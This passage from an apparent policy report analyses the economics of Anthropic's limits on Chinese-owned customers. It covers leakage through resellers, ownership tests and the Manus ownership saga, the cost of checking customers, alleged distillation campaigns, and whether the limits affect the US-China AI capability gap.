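The recovery in output doesn't prove that the programmers got ChatGPT back, because they may have gone back to working without it. The size of the initial fall is also uncertain. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The searches and the Tor data are therefore better evidence of evasion than the programmers' output, though they don't show how many people succeeded.

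Italians could also evade the block more easily than Chinese customers can now. They already had accounts, and OpenAI was complying with an unwelcome order, so it had little reason to pursue users who returned. Anthropic wants to keep its barred customers out and checks payment and identity as well as location. The speed of evasion in Italy is therefore closer to the fastest one could expect than to the usual speed.

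People can resume using a blocked model without its maker regaining the revenue. During the ChatGPT block in Italy, OpenAI refunded users there who had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in March and stopped charging for renewals. Italians who still reached ChatGPT might therefore have been using it for free. Others could turn to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model and stayed available.

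### What leakage does to revenue

The simple calculation of lost revenue at the start assumed that the provider collects the full price whenever a barred customer gets through. The resale market shows that it often doesn't. A better version is

net revenue loss = barred demand × (1 − leakage × share collected) − replacement sales,

where the share collected is how much of the official price the provider actually receives for the leaked use. For a lawful sale to a subsidiary it is close to 100 percent. For a shared subscription it may be 10 or 20 percent, and for a stolen card it is zero.

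This example assumes barred demand of $100 million, leakage of 30 percent and no replacement sales. The table divides the leaked $30 million among three kinds of customer. The amounts are invented, and the last two columns use the same two serving costs as the earlier example of a provider short of computing capacity.

| How barred customers get access | Use at official prices | Provider collects | Cost to serve at 40% of official price | Cost to serve at 80% |
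|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies paying in full | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Shared subscriptions | $15 million | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Free credits and stolen cards | $5 million | nothing | $2 million | $4 million |
| Total | $30 million | $13 million | $12 million | $24 million |

The provider collects 43 percent of the official price on average, so its net revenue loss is $87 million. The loss would have been $70 million if everyone had paid in full.

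Leakage helps profit even less. At the lower serving cost, the provider would have made $60 million from these customers without the limit, and it makes $1 million from the leaked use. At the higher cost, it would have made $20 million without the limit but loses $11 million on the leaked use, so the limit reduces profit by $31 million, compared with $20 million if nobody had got round it. A provider that has to rent expensive computers at short notice, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, may therefore save money by enforcing its limit better.

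The formula can overstate both demand and leakage if it counts all resold tokens. A student who buys $100 worth of tokens for $10 would probably not have paid $100. Only the tokens the student would have bought at the official price belong in barred demand. The student uses the rest only because they are cheap, but serving them still costs the provider money.

Leakage is also likely to be lower when measured by revenue than by number of users. A programmer can easily buy from a reseller, but a large bank or manufacturer has lawyers and auditors, and may be unwilling to send its documents through an unknown company's server to save money on tokens. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. If the barred market is similar, most of the lost revenue would have come from organisations that are less able to buy from a seller on Taobao. Size alone does not rule out evasion, however,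 as ByteDance's reported reimbursements show.

The financial effect of Anthropic's stricter enforcement since August 2026 should therefore depend heavily on which accounts it closes. Anthropic would lose all the revenue from a company in Dubai that pays contract prices and resells to Shanghai, unless the customers found another paid route. But closing an account opened with a stolen card would save it the cost of serving that account. The revenue that Anthropic attributed to customers who broke its rules came mostly from those who paid, so it doesn't measure how much computing went to those who didn't.

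## Ownership tests and changes of ownership

A company that fails an ownership test can sometimes become a lawful customer by changing its owners. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, kept buying Claude and then sold itself to Meta. In 2026 the Chinese government forced Meta to give it up, and the Chinese internet company Tencent became its largest shareholder. Such changes can restore some of the revenue a seller gives up, but a company's new ownership does not necessarily show which government can pressure it.

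### Three versions of the test

An owner holds a direct stake in its own name and an indirect stake through another company. A majority test adds up the stakes of all the barred owners and compares the total with a threshold, usually 50 percent. Control is the power to decide what a company does. It often comes with a majority of the shares, but a founder with 15 percent of them may hold most of the votes. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of control.

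In its announcement, Anthropic treats ownership above 50 percent as one example of control, so a smaller stake could also count, but it doesn't explain how it would decide. The 50 percent threshold applies only to ownership by companies, so it doesn't clearly cover a Singapore firm owned personally by a Chinese citizen. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its policy on supported regions part of its contracts with business customers.

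The US Commerce Department's affiliates rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Until then, the restrictions had generally applied only to the parties named on the list. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the Treasury has long used a similar 50 percent rule for economic sanctions.

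The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension covered all countries. Just before it expired, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. The rule will take effect again then unless the Bureau acts.

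A rule on advanced chips that took effect on November 19, 2026, uses a test based on headquarters instead of ownership percentages. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with their own headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide that much to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

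Companies with an American parent, by contrast, can buy chips more easily. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but largely exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the January 2025 rule, including the export classification for model weights.

Neither of these American rules directly governs sales of API access to models, so each provider's terms still determine whether it serves the Singapore units of large Chinese groups. The affiliates rule extends restrictions on exports, which might not include access over the internet, and the chip rule controls hardware and related software and technology.

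### One company under each test

In a hypothetical case, a group in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Lisbon. Portuguese investors own the rest of the software firm.

One way to measure the group's indirect stake is to multiply:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

The group has a 36 percent economic interest in the Lisbon firm, so the firm passes a majority test under this method. But the group can outvote the Singapore company's other shareholders, and the Singapore company can outvote the Lisbon firm's other shareholders. If the test applies majority ownership at each level, the Singapore company is Chinese-owned, its whole 60 percent stake in the Lisbon firm counts as Chinese, and the Lisbon firm fails.

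The affiliates rule applies through chains of majority ownership. It counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of their owners. If the Shenzhen group is on the Entity List, the rule therefore places the Lisbon firm under the same restrictions, despite the 36 percent. If the group is not on the list, the rule does not apply to the firm.

Anthropic's announcement covers indirect ownership but gives no formula for calculating it, so the Lisbon firm cannot be sure whether it exceeds the threshold. The announcement's wording about control would probably exclude the firm even if it does not. The percentages hardly matter under the chip rule, because the firm's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

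The table compares this firm with two others, assuming that each has its own headquarters outside China and that the affiliates rule is in force.

| Who owns the customer | Anthropic's rule | Affiliates rule | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen group, not on the Entity List, through two 60 percent stakes | Probably barred | Not covered | Covered |
| Two Chinese companies on the Entity List, with 25 percent each | At the threshold but not over it; control unclear | Covered | Probably not covered, without a single parent |
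| A Chinese citizen, not on the Entity List, who owns all of it personally | Not clearly barred | Not covered | Probably not covered |

A customer that passes one test may therefore still have to check the others. A small change in ownership can also affect whether a rule applies. If the two Chinese companies in the second row each sold 1 percent of the firm, their joint stake would fall to 48 percent and the affiliates rule would no longer cover the firm, although the same people would probably still run it.

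### Manus leaves China

Manus is an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market or building a website. Xiao Hong founded the company behind it in Beijing in 2022. According to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a deal that goes to the heart of the* (2026), the founders set up a Singapore company as early as 2023, under a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The agent launched in March 2025 and ran mainly on Claude.

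In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus. Manus then moved its headquarters to Singapore, closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, dismissed all but a core team of its Chinese employees, and blocked users in China. *Identity engineering* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) uses that term for such attempts to stop counting as Chinese.

Sales limits were probably one reason for the move, though not the main one. Manus said leaving China would help it avoid foreign restrictions and use American models such as Claude. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, told The Wire China that "its core product would have disappeared" if Manus had remained a Chinese company. The older ban on customers located in China gave Manus a reason to leave. But Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September, after Manus had moved, so that rule could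 only have given Manus a reason to stay away.

Manus had other reasons for the move. American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Internet Governance Project thinks Manus moved mainly to satisfy those rules after Benchmark invested. Cui Fan, a professor who advises China's commerce ministry, also attributed the company's gradual separation from China to the rules. Xiao said in a podcast that users abroad might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users.

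Anthropic kept Manus as a customer, though its ownership rule might otherwise have excluded the company. Manus said in December 2025 that its subscription revenue was running at $100 million a year, but it has not said how much of that it paid for Claude. If it was 30 percent, Anthropic would have earned about $30 million a year, nearly 14 times what it gets from an average large customer. A company that builds its main product on Claude can therefore add substantially to Anthropic's revenue, even with only about a hundred employees, as Manus had then.

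### Beijing undoes the sale

Meta acquired Manus on December 29, 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. A Meta spokesperson promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China (Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025).

Within two weeks China's commerce ministry confirmed that it was investigating whether Manus had complied with Chinese export control and overseas investment laws. Cui argued that regulators should look mainly at what the company's Chinese entities had sent abroad, when and how, and less at what its Singapore or Cayman companies were selling to Meta. On that reasoning, Manus could not escape Chinese law by moving its headquarters, because engineers had done the early work in China.

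The Chinese government also still had power over the founders. All were Chinese citizens, and Xiao was still the legal representative of the original Beijing company in January. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the authorities called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country.

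On April 27, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026). By then Meta had owned Manus for four months and, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026), had already integrated its operations.

Meta complied. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. *Tencent snatches Manus away from Meta* (ITdaily) described a different plan, in which Manus would continue to operate separately, based in Singapore, with Tencent as its largest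 shareholder.

In August, some of Manus's former investors bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the buyers included Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta, did not take part, and Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake.

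The separation also inconvenienced customers. Manus told some of them in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete everything they had created since Meta's purchase, and that they would lose access for two days. They could back up their work beforehand and restore it later.

On September 1 Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also investing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. The reported valuation of $4 billion is about double what Meta had reportedly offered, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026).

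### Would Manus pass today?

In January 2026 Manus would have passed any of the three tests, because its ultimate parent was Meta. Within months, Beijing had forced a change of owner. Anthropic's worry that the Chinese government can compel companies wherever they operate therefore looks reasonable, but an ownership test would not have detected Beijing's influence over Manus, which came from the founders' citizenship and the company's early work in China, not from its shareholders.

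Still, no public evidence shows that Beijing obtained Manus's data, which the company says it stores in the United States and Singapore, or used the company's access to Claude. The forced sale is therefore good evidence that Beijing had influence over Manus, but weak evidence that it would use that influence for spying or distillation.

Since the buyback, it is less clear whether Anthropic's rule excludes Manus. Tencent is the largest shareholder, but the reports do not give the size of its stake. The rule excludes Manus if companies with headquarters in China together own more than half of it. If the founders personally hold a large part of the shares, the Chinese companies' total could be below 50 percent, and Anthropic would have to decide whether those companies control the business anyway.

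Investment funds make the count even harder. A fund may be registered in the Cayman Islands, have managers in Beijing and invest money from American universities. Anthropic's threshold depends on where the owner has its headquarters. For such a fund, that probably means its managers' office, even if most of the money comes from outside China. Under the chip rule, Manus may well pass as long as its headquarters are in Singapore and its parent is not a Chinese company.

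### Other companies that separated from China

HeyGen, an AI video software company, started in Shenzhen and later moved to Los Angeles. Benchmark led a $60 million investment in HeyGen in 2024, a year before backing Manus. HeyGen moved before Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, so here too investment and access to the American market are more likely reasons for the move than the rule.

TikTok separated from its Chinese parent under direct pressure from the US government. ByteDance, which developed the app and its recommendation algorithm, had already split its Chinese and foreign services and planned to keep American users' data in the United States. These steps did not satisfy American regulators, according to the Internet Governance Project. Under a deal in late 2025, ByteDance cut its stake in the American business to 19.9 percent, and a new joint venture led by American investors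 took control of user data, critical algorithms and content decisions.

After the sale, the American joint venture should pass Anthropic's 50 percent threshold, while ByteDance itself still fails. If the venture buys Claude, Anthropic gains a customer it would previously have had to refuse. At least on paper, the new owners also took responsibility for the data and the algorithms. The US government had to threaten a ban to get these changes, and no AI company could make such a threat to a customer.

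These cases are too few to show how often sales limits lead companies to restructure. All three companies also had foreign customers who gave them a strong reason to separate from China. A Chinese manufacturer that uses Claude to write manuals at its Vietnamese factory would almost certainly switch to another model rather than sell the factory to keep its subscription.

Beijing's intervention probably makes such moves less attractive, because Chinese founders now know that the government may investigate a company after it has moved and undo its sale to an American buyer. Announcement No. 48, the draft controls on AI technology, could add another obstacle by requiring a licence to move restricted technology abroad. If fewer start-ups leave China, fewer will become lawful customers of American providers, and those providers will recover less of the revenue they lose under an ownership rule.

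### The cost of checking

The available estimates leave out most of the work of identifying a customer's owners. Thomson Reuters reports the Bureau's estimate that suspending the affiliates rule would avoid about 245 licence applications in a year. At the Bureau's estimate of about 30 minutes per application, that would save roughly 120 hours of paperwork. This total excludes the research an exporter must do on customers who turn out not to need a licence.

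This research can be difficult because many countries do not publish the names of a company's shareholders. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Skadden, recommends using the suspension to close "ownership visibility gaps". The new chip rule requires "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Chip sellers and data centres will have to pay for these checks even when a customer turns out to have no Chinese owner.

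An AI company can more easily justify the cost of reviewing a large customer than a small one. If a proper review cost $500 (an invented figure), reviewing all of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 large customers would cost about $6 million, which is very small compared with the revenue they bring in. But reviewing a small business that spends $230 a year would cost more than the business pays. Anthropic therefore has good reason to investigate large customers and to rely on cheaper checks, such as payment details and patterns of use, for the rest.

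Providers also need to check a customer's ownership more than once. Manus's largest shareholder changed from Benchmark to Meta to Tencent within a year. A provider that last checked in January 2026 would still think Manus belonged to Meta. Contracts can require customers to report such changes, but a customer that expects to lose access has little reason to do so promptly.

Simple checks can lead a provider to turn away people it is willing to serve. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) covers an update to Anthropic's policy that took effect on November 12, 2026. Some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. These reports are anecdotal and don't establish why Anthropic closed any particular account.

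According to EconoTimes, the updated policy depends on where users live and who owns their company, not on citizenship. A Chinese engineer at a German-owned firm in Berlin should therefore be able to use Claude. If Anthropic treated a Chinese passport as a sign that a customer was barred, it would lose some of these users for no benefit under its own rules. Nobody outside the company knows how often this happens, so the estimated cost of the ownership rule should not include a figure for it.

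A provider could base eligibility more on who controls a company and less on ownership percentages, so that a barred group could not become eligible just by selling a few shares. American investment policy is moving this way. The COINS Act, a newer law on investment abroad, covers companies under Chinese "direction or control" even where the ownership share is small, according to the Internet Governance Project. But judging control takes more work than adding up shares, and a customer cannot easily predict the result. A Singapore start-up with a 30 percent Chinese investor might choose a different model rather than build its product on one it could lose after a review.

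## Whether lost sales or blocked access changes the capability lead

Refusing Chinese-owned customers has probably set Anthropic's research back by a month at most, and perhaps not at all, because the company has had more money than it could spend on computing hardware. Keeping its models away from rival laboratories could help its lead more than the lost sales hurt it. But by Anthropic's account, at least one laboratory it had barred kept using Claude on a large scale. Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models are also too rough to show whether the policy has lengthened or shortened the lead by a month or two.

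### Market size and research

The best evidence that lost sales slow research comes from other industries. The effect is hard to establish because a larger market attracts research, but a good new product also enlarges its own market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoided this problem by using the aging of the large American post-war generation, which drug companies didn't control and which raised the number of likely buyers for some kinds of drug and lowered it for others. A 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs in that category, including generic copies. Another version of the paper counted only non-generic drugs and found an increase of about 5 percent.

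Later work found a much weaker response. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, counted only new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) and estimated that a 1 percent larger market leads to about 0.25 percent more of them. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied the American programme that began insuring older people's prescriptions in 2006 and found no causal effect on biomedical research over the next decade. Extra demand seems to bring more products to market, but it may not produce more of the science behind them.

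Evidence on exporters is closer to the case of a firm that loses foreign customers. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) followed French firms whose export markets grew or shrank for reasons outside their control. When foreign demand rose, all kinds of firms immediately sold more and hired more people. Patenting rose only two to five years later, and the firms that were already more productive accounted for the increase.

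These estimates don't apply directly to an AI company. If Anthropic's ownership rule cost it 4 to 7 percent of its 2025 revenue, the estimate by Dubois and colleagues would imply 1 to 2 percent less innovation, and Acemoglu and Linn's would imply 16 to 42 percent less. The second range isn't credible, because Acemoglu and Linn measured how many drugs all companies together bring to a category when its whole market grows, not how one company responds to losing a few customers.

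The French results are more useful for their timing and for which firms responded. A leading developer would probably turn extra foreign sales into more research than a weak one would, so losing those sales may reduce its research more. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to competition, because a growing market attracts more firms and this discourages the less productive ones from innovating. By the same reasoning, an American company that stops selling in a market may encourage weaker local developers to innovate by reducing the competition they face.

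### The lost sales beside Anthropic's money

The upper end of the executive's estimate, $300 million, is tiny compared with the money Anthropic has available. Mowshowitz calculated from the October listing documents that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the higher figure may include other holdings. The loss is about 0.2 percent of $131 billion, and about 0.04 percent of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic had by then committed to spend on computing.

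Both sums have grown since. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees from its November share sale, and another $26.0 billion from seven companies that bought shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). Its computing commitments had reached $900.9 billion by the time of its final prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

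Still, the $800 billion covers contracts that run for many years, while the $300 million may be a single year's loss, so it is fairer to compare the loss with spending over the same period. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. That is more likely the total for all purposes. Tully puts all computing at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and Anthropic's first-quarter computing costs were apparently below its revenue of $4.7 billion, which would put the half-year total below $10.3 billion. A loss of $300 million a year is $150 million per half-year, or about 1.5 percent of the $9.7 billion.

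A rough formula turns a loss of computing into a delay. Suppose that a developer's progress depends on how much computing it can use, and that this amount grows steadily. If it loses a share *s* of its computing, and the amount normally multiplies by *g* each year, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g).

Anthropic spent a little over four times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. With *g* = 4, losing 1.5 percent of its computing would delay the company by about four days. The higher estimate of lost sales, which assumes the barred customers' spending grew as fast as everyone else's, is about $2.2 billion over those nine months. That equals about 11 percent of Anthropic's computing spending, and losing that share would delay the company by about a month.

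The true delay is probably shorter because the formula leaves out several factors. Anthropic would have spent part of the lost revenue on serving the customers who paid it. It also had over $100 billion in the bank, so it didn't have to cut research by a dollar for every dollar of lost sales. And in 2026 it was short of computers, not money, so turning customers away may even have freed some computers for research.

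Any effect would also be slow to appear. Anthropic arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if the sales it gave up in September 2025 made it order less, the shortage would have begun between September 2026 and March 2027.

A rival could gain only a little from the same lost sales. If a Chinese laboratory received the full $300 million and spent it on advanced chips at an assumed $30,000 each, it could buy 10,000 of them. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that DeepSeek would need about 280,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to match the size of Colossus 2, an American data centre, as of March 2026. If the same customers had paid Zhipu's discounted prices, their spending would have covered fewer than 1,500 chips.

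### When lost sales would matter more

The comparison with Anthropic's cash would be misleading if that cash depended on the foreign sales. Investors invest because they expect future revenue, and a limit can reduce that expectation by far more than it reduces this year's sales. Anthropic received $117.6 billion in November from the share sale and the private placement. If fear of wider limits had lowered the share price by 10 percent, the same number of shares would have raised $11.8 billion less, about 40 times the $300 million.

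There is little sign that this happened. Anthropic went public 14 months after it adopted the ownership rule and less than five months after the June order ended. Its listing documents warned investors about possible limits on China-linked customers, yet the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price. A limit that closed Europe or India to American models would be a much harder test, since customers outside the United States supply about a third of Anthropic's revenue.

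Fixed costs could also make a modest loss of revenue more serious. By Tully's count, about 70 percent of Anthropic's main computing contracts by value can't be cancelled, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due within 12 months of September 30, 2026. Four times third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. Anthropic can cover the difference from its reserves for some time, but it acknowledges in its listing documents, quoted by Kahn, that it must add customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. If growth stalled and investors became cautious at the same time, losing 5 percent of revenue could force the company to cut research because it could not cut the contracts.

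The third case is a long contest. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues published in August 2026, argues that enough demand lets companies lower their costs, pay for research and justify larger construction projects. China has such demand in its protected home market. The report also argues that no Western market is large enough alone, so the United States and its allies need to combine theirs. A limit that drives away allied customers, as the June order might have done if it had lasted, works against that plan, but one that covers only Chinese-owned companies does not.

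### What Anthropic alleges about distillation

A rival that loses access to Claude might lose more than Anthropic loses in sales. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with the model, about 150,000 of them from DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day, which would suggest that MiniMax valued having the newest version.

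The largest accusation came in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, names Alibaba's Qwen laboratory as the alleged culprit. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) dates the 28.8 million exchanges described earlier to between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. If the allegation is true, Alibaba collected nearly twice as much in about six weeks as the other three laboratories' combined total.

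Anthropic identified the laboratories from its own account records, which outsiders can't inspect, and it competes with all four. Before Anthropic made its accusations, DeepSeek had publicly answered a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model in September 2025, the researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained AI-generated text.

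If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, its ownership rule failed to prevent distillation, which was one of its purposes. The rule had been in force for more than seven months when the alleged campaign began. OpenAI, which accepted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as a customer, also suspended Alibaba users over suspected distillation. This is a single case, but it suggests that how quickly a provider detects distillation matters more than whether it lets the parent company buy.

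### How much distillation adds

Experiments show that distillation can help a great deal, though none measures its effect on the national gap. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 has the clearest comparison. DeepSeek trained one copy of a mid-sized Qwen model on problems with checkable answers, without help from a stronger model. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems on a difficult school mathematics competition, and the second solved 73 percent. On graduate-level science questions the difference was smaller, 55 percent against 62.

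These results probably overstate what a laboratory would gain from Claude. DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could see all of its reasoning, while American providers now mostly hide the reasoning or show customers a summary. The student model was also fairly small and had much room to improve. A laboratory whose model is already close to Claude's level would gain less from each example.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, an older study by Gudibande and colleagues (2023), was much less favourable to distillation. They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and at first human raters liked the results about as much as ChatGPT's own. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but were hardly any better at tasks that the training examples did not cover. Newer methods may well do better, because the 2023 models copied short answers, which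 contain much less to learn from than long worked solutions. The study is still a good reason not to judge a distilled model by how much it sounds like the original.

The alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are 36 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment. But they are few compared with the trillions of words used in a model's initial training, so distillation can't replace that stage. A laboratory still needs its own strong base model and a lot of computing power, and it can't copy an American model until that model is on sale. Distillation can therefore shorten a lag considerably, but it is unlikely by itself to put the copier ahead.

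### Using a rival's model to do research

A laboratory can also benefit from Claude by using it to write code, check experiments and find errors, as other software companies do. The reported use of Claude Code at ByteDance and Ant may have been mostly of this kind. This use requires far fewer messages than distillation, looks like ordinary work and becomes more valuable as the models improve.

Anthropic's amended prospectus suggests that frontier models are quickly becoming more valuable for AI research. The company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own internal definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. Mowshowitz reads the October version as describing a business that expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If the models speed up Anthropic's research that much, a competitor who can buy them should get some of the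 same benefit.

A barred laboratory loses only the difference between Claude and the best model it can use instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude makes a research team work 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and that a Chinese model makes it 1.3 times as fast. In six months, the team with Claude does work that would take nine months without AI, and the team with the Chinese model does 7.8 months' worth. The second team needs nearly another month to finish the same amount of work as the first. If the Chinese model made it 1.45 times as fast, the second team would need only about six more days.

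The benefit of a better programming assistant could also be smaller than this because research teams have to wait for experiments to run. A team short of chips would mostly end up with a longer queue of experiments. Anthropic can also use unreleased models in its own research, and no change to its sales rules would give rivals access to those.

### How large the gap is

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long it took a Chinese model to match a given score after an American model reached it.

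The gap looks smaller on other measures. Stanford University's AI Index uses scores from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. On that measure, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024, 1.7 percent in February 2025 and 2.7 percent in March 2026. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues rated China "at parity" in AI models with the G7 countries and their partners, but rated the G7 and its partners dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure.

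These findings are compatible. A model that is seven months behind may be nearly as good at everyday questions, the kind people mostly ask on comparison sites, and clearly worse at long programming tasks. A buyer choosing a customer-service tool could well consider the two models equal. A government worried about hacking would care more about the hardest tasks. Even the average gap of seven months is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure by 2028. Both sides have released several stronger models since these measurements.

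### Whether the gap moved after a sales limit

On the Stanford figures, most of the American lead disappeared between January 2024 and February 2025, a period that included OpenAI's withdrawal from China in July 2024. If access to American models had been the main thing keeping Chinese laboratories close, the lead would probably have grown. However, large customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and other American models were still accessible.

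The capability lead grew from 1.7 percent in February 2025 to 2.7 percent in March 2026. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule seven months into that period, so some of the increase may have come before the rule. Anthropic would want the lead to grow, but the increase is small, and a single new model can change the figure by as much.

The June 2026 order was far too brief to affect anyone's research much. A comparison of models on sale during the shutdown might have shown a smaller American lead, even though Anthropic still had the models and still knew how to build them.

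Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has varied by ten months, so an effect of one or two months could not be distinguished from the effects of other changes. The most important of these changes was in the supply of chips. Chinese laboratories trained on Nvidia hardware bought before successive American rules took effect, on smuggled chips, and on rented computers abroad. Their access to all three changed during the same years as the sales limits.

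The United States also loosened its limits on chip sales to China after Anthropic tightened its limits on model sales. Four months after the ownership rule, the Commerce Department dropped its presumption against licensing H200 sales to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). IAPS estimates that exports at the maximum allowed would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its expected 2026 level. Far fewer chips got through. But if a laboratory had received a large shipment that spring and released a much better model in the autumn, the gap would have narrowed for reasons unrelated to Claude.

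China's own chips can't yet make up the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind through 2030.

Several other things affect the measured gap. Chinese laboratories learn from published research, and American ones sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. If American companies slowed down for safety reasons, as Amodei has proposed, the gap could shrink even if the limits on sales stayed the same.

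### Rhodium Group's scenarios for computing power

The best recent forecasts of how policy might affect the lead concern chips and rented computers. In its December 2026 paper, Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the large American cloud companies. In the other, his administration and Congress strictly enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, which differ in how well China expands its own chip production.

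| American computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement looks much better for the United States if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, and only somewhat better if it expands quickly. But Huang argued that controls themselves push China to build its own industry. If he is right, strict enforcement could lead to fast Chinese expansion and a deal to slow expansion, and the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold either way. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei suggest that fast expansion will be difficult whatever Washington does, which strengthens the case for enforcement. Rhodium Group itself expects something between strict enforcement and a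 deal, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing whom it listens to.

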